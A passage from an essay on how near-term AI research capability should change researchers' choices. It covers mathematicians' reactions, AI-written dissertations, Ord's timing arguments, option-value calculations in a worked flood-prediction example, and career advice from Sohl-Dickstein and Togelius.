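Students have traditionally proved their ability by publishing new theorems. Baker says that a good publication record has served as a proxy for mathematical ability, but is rapidly becoming a less reliable one. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. Students could then learn from problems that AI has already solved and still show their ability.

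The value of research training still depends partly on how long people will need trained researchers. If AI does all research better than people by 2030, a student who finishes a PhD in 2031 may never use it for research. The student might still teach or use the same analytical skills in another job. Etingof and Gerovitch note that mathematics PhDs who leave academia have historically had excellent job prospects. They expect employers to keep needing these skills, though that is also a forecast.

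#### AI writing in dissertations

Students can also miss out on training by letting AI do the work for them. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) used the detection software Pangram to look for AI-generated text in the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who earned US STEM doctorates between 2019 and May 2026. They also compared a sample of abstracts with the full dissertations to confirm that the abstracts were representative.

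No AI writing was found in dissertations filed before 2023, but it was found in 29% of those filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Gross and colleagues worry about AI writing because researchers often discover flaws in their logic or methods when they write their ideas down precisely.

They then used LinkedIn profiles to find where the graduates went to work. Among people from the same program and cohort, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to enter academic research and more likely to go into industry. The pattern was strongest among students from the United States.

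Comparing students within a program and cohort rules out some explanations, such as that students at lower-ranked universities use AI more and also find it harder to get academic jobs. But it doesn't show that AI writing changed anyone's career, because many students may have chosen their careers before using AI to write. A student with a job offer from a company has less reason to spend weeks polishing a dissertation.

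Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a program's 100 students have always planned to go into industry. Of these, 40% let AI write part of their dissertations, compared with 18% of those who want to stay in academia. All the students then follow their original plans.

| | Enter academic research | Enter industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writing in the dissertation | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| No AI writing | 41 | 30 | 71 |

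Of the students who used AI, 31% enter academic research, compared with 58% of the others, even though AI didn't affect anyone's choice. The same pattern could appear if struggling students relied more on AI and were also more likely to leave academia.

Even if AI writing did push people toward industry, this wouldn't prove that they had learned less. Companies hire many excellent scientists, and Gross and colleagues call career outcomes only a "potential proxy" for the quality of training. A better test would be to assign students at random to write with or without AI, and later compare how well the two groups find mistakes in new research. If the students who wrote without AI did better, that would be a strong argument for doing the work, but it would apply to almost any dissertation topic.

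### Community and enjoyment

Etingof and Gerovitch list four functions of mathematics, one of which is being part of human culture. They consider this function "irreducibly human" and expect it to need people as interpreters and communicators even if AI makes most of the discoveries.

For Yu, doing research feels like joining a conversation with everyone who has developed mathematics over hundreds or thousands of years, and Yu fears that machines talking to machines will now dominate it. Yu understands the view that "a theorem is a theorem no matter who proved it", but compares AI mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs by a favorite band, which Yu wouldn't buy. Häggström feels the same way about chess. But Yu's view doesn't answer Häggström's point about taxpayers, because Yu is a professional mathematician.

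Etingof and Gerovitch have a partial answer. They say society has long supported pure mathematics for the knowledge it gives, not only for its practical uses, and that donors have endowed some positions specifically for academic mathematics. So the public and donors already pay for mathematics that most of them will never understand. But they may be paying for the knowledge, and if AI can provide it more cheaply, they might see less reason to pay mathematicians.

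Some evidence suggests that AI changes how scientists work together. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. AI adoption was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists and a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. These figures predate current models and may partly reflect which scientists adopted AI early.

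In late October, Ben Green and Jon Keating of the University of Oxford convened a meeting at the Royal Society on how mathematicians should respond to AI. More than 750 people watched online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* Green opened by saying that mathematics could have a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat".

A community needs problems its members care about, but it can usually do without any particular one. Enjoyment depends more on the particular problem, and someone who has loved one since graduate school may get little pleasure from another. If they enjoy the work itself, they lose nothing by continuing until an AI solves the problem, and perhaps nothing by continuing afterwards. Baker expects mathematicians to carry on for the same reason people still play chess. But if someone wants to be the first person to know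 the answer, a forecast that AI will soon find it is a good reason to choose something else.

Quanta Magazine quotes Aaronson, responding to the Navier–Stokes announcement, as never again expecting to prove a theorem for the reason that "I'm actually needed to prove it". Aaronson may still prove theorems for pleasure or to understand them. But Nicholas Williams, who also responded in Proofs and Prompts, sees the ability to solve problems as part of what set mathematicians apart, and its loss as sad for people who like solving them.

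### Work that AI has already overtaken

Mathematicians have mostly mourned the work they can no longer expect to do, and have said much less about whether their past work was a waste. In Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*, the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin says that all the avenues of research he had "are now gone". IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports his warning that the October release could discourage young scholars. Losing his plans, and perhaps future colleagues, doesn't make his published theorems any less true or useful. Likewise, Aaronson's "again" implies that people once needed him to prove theorems.

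Others think AI companies have benefited from past work without giving enough back. Wilton calls it a basic injustice that OpenAI's valuable models learned to reason from work that mathematicians shared for free. Baker is in mourning partly because much of the news coverage of Navier–Stokes didn't mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Both complaints assume that the earlier work mattered. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to care less about who proved something first, but they also suggest using AI to repair and formalize the existing literature, which would be pointless if that literature no longer had value.

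Baker's colleague Mohammad Ghomi recalled a story by the poet Rumi. A poor man finds a puddle of rainwater in the desert and carries a jug of it to the caliph in Baghdad, thinking it precious. The caliph fills the jug with gold, then has him shown the Tigris, which flows behind the palace. The water was worth nothing in Baghdad, but it could have saved a life in the desert. Many theorems that AI can now prove in an hour were similarly valuable when people first proved them.

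Research can also suffer when AI shows that one of its assumptions was false. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) covers scientists' reactions after OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day in October that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one chooses "true" or "false" for each of many variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables.

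Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either, by proving that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for 3-SAT. These proofs are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to think the other problems are hard. A researcher who spent years on such proofs has lost the conclusions that made them interesting.

But some of the same research had shown that a faster method for 3-SAT would give faster methods for other problems, such as coloring a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. Those proofs became more useful when the hypothesis was disproved, because they immediately extended the AI's result to problems the AI hadn't been asked about.

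## Choosing which work to do now and which to leave

The computer scientists who relied on the exponential time hypothesis chose their problems years before AI disproved it. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) weighs the risk of such bad luck against the advantages of starting early. Ord asked when people should work to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes, but his reasons apply to most research. They also help test the redundancy argument's last premise, that the effort has a better use now.

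### Reasons to work late or early

Ord's main reason for delaying work is that the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what will help, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safe may then find that another part of the problem was more important, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Someone who waited would know this before starting.

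Other considerations favor working early. The sooner people discover that they are heading in the wrong direction, the less effort they waste, so they should decide early what to work on. Ord calls this decision course setting. Self-improvement is also more useful the sooner it happens, because someone who earns a degree at 25 can use it for longer than someone who earns it at 50.

Growth means using an hour of work now to get more hours later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work in two or three decades. Ord thought an hour spent early on persuading people to join a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

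Ord was least certain about serial depth, the number of steps that people must do one after another. The business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most, so they were little help in deciding how many decades ahead to start work.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much. He anticipated the redundancy argument in part of his reasoning, which was that somebody might have done the research anyway and that later tools might have made it easier. He made an exception for early research that helps people find out whether a danger is real, or that attracts academics and donors to the subject.

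### When the wait is three years

Ord assumed most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Some of his reasons look very different over a three-year horizon, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Over 30 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth: what one hour of work becomes at 16.6% a year | 100 hours | 1.6 hours |
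| Self-improvement: how much a year of training must raise productivity to pay for itself | 3.4% | 50% |
| Serial depth: share of the available time taken up by a two-year chain of steps | 7% | 67% |

When time is short, growth and long training lose most of their advantage. Someone who has three years and spends one of them training must do three years' work in the other two just to break even. The time a project needs for steps that can't be skipped or done in parallel matters much more, because a project with two years of such steps has to start within the first year to finish in three.

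Course setting is still worthwhile because it takes little time. If two weeks of thought lead a researcher to a project that makes the next three years 10% more productive, the researcher gains about fifteen weeks of work.

Nearsightedness is less of a problem in one way, since people can predict three years ahead better than thirty and can already experiment on today's AI systems. But AI is now far more likely than in 2014 to redo a piece of research soon after it appears. These changes have opposite effects, so Ord's guess of less than a tenth is a poor guide to research today. Ord recommended focusing on course setting, self-improvement and growth for only about a decade, which ended in 2024, and then moving toward research on specific risks.

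### When to wait for news

Companies face a similar choice when they can build a factory now or wait to see if demand holds up. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied irreversible projects whose benefits and costs change unpredictably. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

The more familiar rule is to invest whenever the benefits exceed the costs. McDonald and Siegel pointed out in a 1982 draft that this rule leaves out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares the opportunity to invest to a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. A company that invests gives up the chance to wait for news.

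A researcher can't get back a year spent on a project, so it can be worth waiting to see whether an AI produces the result first.

#### A worked example

Suppose a hydrologist could spend one year developing a better way to predict floods. As in the earlier forecast, an AI would produce an equally good method in year 2 with probability 1/2, in year 5 with probability 1/4, or in year 12 with probability 1/4. Let B be what people gain from each year of using the method. Let C be the value of everything the hydrologist gives up to develop it, including the best other use of the year.

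If the hydrologist starts now, people get the method in year 1 and have it one, four or eleven years sooner. The project is worth

(½ × 1 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 11)B − C = 4.25B − C

The hydrologist could instead wait two years and start only if no AI has delivered by then. The method would be ready in year 3, and people would have it two or nine years sooner. This plan is worth

(¼ × 2 + ¼ × 9)B − ½C = 2.75B − 0.5C

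On average, waiting loses 1.5B and saves half of C, because there is a 50% chance that an AI makes the work unnecessary. The hydrologist should therefore start now if C is below 3B, wait and see if C is between 3B and 5.5B, and leave the project if C is above 5.5B.

| Cost of the project | Value of starting now | Value of waiting two years | Value of starting now, using only the median date | Best choice |
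|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.75B | 2.5B | 0.5B | Start now |
| 2B | 2.25B | 1.75B | −B | Start now |
| 4B | 0.25B | 0.75B | −3B | Wait and see |
| 5B | −0.75B | 0.25B | −4B | Wait and see |
| 7B | −2.75B | −0.75B | −6B | Leave it |

If the project costs 4B, its benefits exceed its cost, but waiting is worth more than starting now. In this example, the hydrologist should start at once only if the benefits are at least about 1.4 times the cost, so McDonald and Siegel's factor of two doesn't apply everywhere.

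Someone who used only the median date would assume that the AI arrives in year 2 and that the project gains just one year. They would therefore reject the project whenever C exceeded B. If C were 2B, they would forgo an expected gain of 2.25B.

Naming something else worth doing therefore can't settle the sixth premise. If the best alternative is worth 2B and there are no other costs, the hydrologist should still develop the flood method. The value assigned to the alternative should also account for the possibility that an AI might soon do that work too.

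#### If the AI is late

If year 2 passes and no AI has delivered, the hydrologist has learned that, on this forecast, the AI will take until year 5 or year 12. The value of starting has therefore risen from 4.25B − C to 5.5B − C, even though an AI may now seem very close.

If C is more than 5B, it is better to wait again and decide in year 5. By then, only the year-12 possibility would remain, and the project would be worth doing at any cost below 6B. With this extra choice, the hydrologist should abandon the project completely only if it costs more than 6B.

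Waiting is useful here because the hydrologist learns a lot in year 2. Suppose instead that an AI has a 30% chance of doing the work in any given year, however long people have already waited. If none has done it after a year, the hydrologist faces the same choice as before. A project worth more than it costs should then start immediately, because waiting can only reduce its expected value.

#### What the calculation leaves out

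The example doesn't discount later benefits. Discounting them at 3% a year would lower the limits from 3B and 5.5B to about 2.6B and 4.7B. The example also assumes that nobody else is developing a similar method. A similar method developed by someone else would reduce the value of the hydrologist's work.

A bigger omission is that when the AI arrives might depend on what the hydrologist does. If the AI needs flood measurements that only this project would collect, waiting could delay the AI too. A deadline could also change the answer. If a city has to decide in 18 months where to build a flood barrier, a method that arrives in year 3 is too late for that decision, even if people could use it for years afterward.

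The hydrologist can also stop partway through, which makes starting less risky than the calculation suggests. Sohl-Dickstein recommends asking how soon a project will give some sign of whether the idea is good, and how much of the work would be useful elsewhere if the project failed. Two weeks spent testing the method on one river might reveal a fatal flaw before the hydrologist commits the rest of the year.

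### Which work becomes cheaper

The example also assumes that the project costs the same whenever it starts. Suppose most of the work is programming, and AI will cut the cost to a quarter within two years. If the project costs 2B now, waiting is worth 2.5B and starting now is worth 2.25B, so the hydrologist should wait. If most of the cost is instead fieldwork that AI can't make cheaper, waiting is worth 1.75B and the hydrologist should start now.

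This supports a suggestion from a reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, who proposed delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other kinds of work. The reader noted that delay has a drawback, because finished engineering may be especially useful for showing other people what a line of research can do. A small demonstration might provide most of that benefit now and leave the full project for later.

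A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* proposed three kinds of alignment work to do before AI takes over most research:

- **Work that lets people use AI safely to speed up research.** The main example is better ways to supervise AI, which people need before they hand over the research.
- **Work that AI will be slow to speed up.** The commenter's examples are highly conceptual questions and policy. Waiting saves little if the work will be just as hard in three years.
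- **Work that could make a hard problem easy to speed up.** The commenter mentions the theory group at the Alignment Research Center, and thinks a few years of hard work might turn some problems into ones that AI can help with.

The case for early policy work is stronger than the case for early conceptual work. Passing a law can require negotiations, hearings and votes, and better AI may not shorten these much. Conceptual work might take much less effort if AI gets better at judging ideas, so someone who does it now is assuming that this won't happen soon, and that assumption could easily be wrong.

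Making a vague problem precise, as a doctor does when deciding what counts as recovery, gains little if an AI could soon do it just as well.

Andrews considers what would happen in economics if models became excellent at coding, writing and proofs but stayed bad at taste, judgment and choosing problems. The best investments would then be skills that are scarce and hard for models. New statistical methods would be valuable if they solved problems economists have now, not ones from the older literature. Andrews therefore tells students in econometrics, the study of such methods, to attend at least two meetings on applied research every week from their third year.

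The table applies the rule to several kinds of work. "Start now" assumes that the work is worth its cost.

| Kind of work | What happens if people wait two years | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Large software project that nobody needs soon | The cost probably falls sharply | Write down the plan and build it later |
| Measurements that take years | The data come later, and some can never be recovered | Start now |
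| Methods for supervising AI | They may not be ready when people need them | Start now |
| Policy | Negotiations and votes still take time | Start now |
| Theory with no clear test | The saving depends on how quickly AI's judgment improves | Do the parts that will help people direct AI |
| Proof of a stated conjecture that nobody is waiting for | An AI may well find it, and people lose little by waiting | Leave it, unless the work is worthwhile for its own sake |

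#### Which project to do first

A researcher who plans to do two projects also has to choose an order. Suppose the hydrologist wants to spend another year on a soil survey that no AI will ever do. People would lose one year of the flood method's use, worth B, if the survey came first, and one year of the survey's benefits if the flood method came first.

The flood method should therefore go first if its yearly benefit is greater, even if the survey is worth far more in total because people will use it for decades. Sometimes people should hurry to finish work that AI will soon be able to do, because they can only gain from doing it before then. This is the opposite of the usual advice to move at once to work that AI can't do.

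### Sohl-Dickstein's advice for short timelines

The example of two years against three days comes from a talk Sohl-Dickstein gave at MIT in August 2025. He gave another version at Stanford in June 2026. In the slides, he assumes that people have two to five years left to contribute intellectually. He says a project should take less time than the characteristic timescale of AI's exponential growth, and "otherwise, it's better to wait" for a newer model.

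Taken literally, this rule would exclude most research. Sohl-Dickstein said at Stanford that the length of the software tasks models could do had grown about tenfold in less than a year, according to a shortened transcript in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). If research sped up at that rate, the limit would be about five months. But the wait calculation behind that limit assumes that people have to keep the tools they start with. Most researchers can switch to a new model midway, and Sohl-Dickstein himself advises choosing methods that improve as AI does.

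Sohl-Dickstein's questions for choosing a project are more useful than the time limit. One is whether the result will still matter when the project finishes. Good candidates include foundational datasets, experiments that are hard to repeat, and work that changes which questions other people ask.

The choice also depends on how many people are already doing the same work. If everyone immediately agrees that a project is a good idea, Sohl-Dickstein takes this as a sign that perhaps ten other people are working on it. He prefers projects that get odd looks at first but whose value he can explain clearly. Such projects probably also face less competition from AI, since many people will give a new model the obvious problems first.

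One piece of the 2025 advice applies less well now than the rest. Sohl-Dickstein warned researchers to be very suspicious when they think they have a new conceptual insight, because success almost always comes from execution. By June 2026, he described Claude as a very capable and willing graduate student whose research judgment was still poor. If that is right, execution is becoming easy, and a good idea gives a researcher more of an advantage than before.

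#### Careers

Sohl-Dickstein prepared the talk after a graduate student told him that artificial general intelligence was about three years away, then described plans to finish a PhD, do a postdoc and look for a faculty job. He thought the forecast should affect the student's career plans.

The forecast and the academic plan aren't necessarily inconsistent. A student might think three years is most likely but still see a substantial chance of fifteen, and the academic plan would be worthwhile in those slower cases. It would be a mistake, though, to have no plan for the faster cases, or never to have compared the academic path with the alternatives.

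Sohl-Dickstein also argues that AI creates a level of risk that no career can avoid, so people should choose the option with the greatest upside. That conclusion doesn't follow from the risk alone. Suppose a secure job is worth 5, and a risky one has a 40% chance of being worth 12 and is otherwise worth nothing, for an average of 4.8. If there is a 50% chance that AI makes both worthless, their average values fall to 2.5 and 2.4, so the secure job is still slightly better. Andrews reasoned in a similar way about which skills to learn.

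The argument is stronger when the secure path's rewards come late. Someone who spends six years in temporary posts hoping for tenure could make all the sacrifices and then lose the reward. A job that is interesting or useful from the first month doesn't have this problem.

#### The case for slower work

Sohl-Dickstein admits that this approach discourages open-ended exploration, which he finds "horrifying" but probably unavoidable. At Stanford, he said slow, free exploration was his favorite way of doing science, according to 新浪科技's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026). When someone asked whether researchers need such exploration to develop good taste, he replied that it was valuable but that tools might make it more efficient.

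In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026), who studies AI and games, argues for going slowly, though he doesn't mention Sohl-Dickstein. He finds that an agent can now turn an idea into a "fairly solid but also quite boring paper", the kind that used to be a respectable first publication for a PhD student. But he doesn't think students should hand over as much work as possible. He compares using agents to flying, which is a quick way to reach places that already have airports, and says that someone who walks sees more on the way and may find a path that isn't on the map.

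Togelius also warns of "understanding debt", which builds up when agents do so much that a researcher no longer follows what is happening and starts giving worse instructions. Togelius has several half-finished projects that he will probably never publish, because he doesn't understand them well enough and isn't willing to make the effort to.

Togelius and Sohl-Dickstein disagree less than they seem to, since both use AI heavily and tell researchers to write their own first drafts. Togelius's argument is strongest for exploration that leads to new questions, where AI is weaker and it is harder to predict when AI will be able to do the work. It gives less reason to write every line of code by hand, although he argues that implementing an algorithm teaches a student things that importing it doesn't. A student could implement the few methods central to a project by hand and let an agent handle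 the rest.

Bessis advises the student who asked whether research was "all for naught" to finish the PhD, but not necessarily to look for an academic job afterward. He suggests reviewing every year or so what the technology can now do and whether the work matters to anyone beyond a small circle of colleagues. A simpler test is whether the student would still do the work if they didn't need to earn a living or impress anyone.

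Being interested in a problem makes working on it less of a sacrifice, though it doesn't make the problem important. If the flood method would require a sacrifice of 3.5B, the hydrologist should wait two years, but if they would enjoy the work enough to reduce that to 2.5B, it is better to start now.
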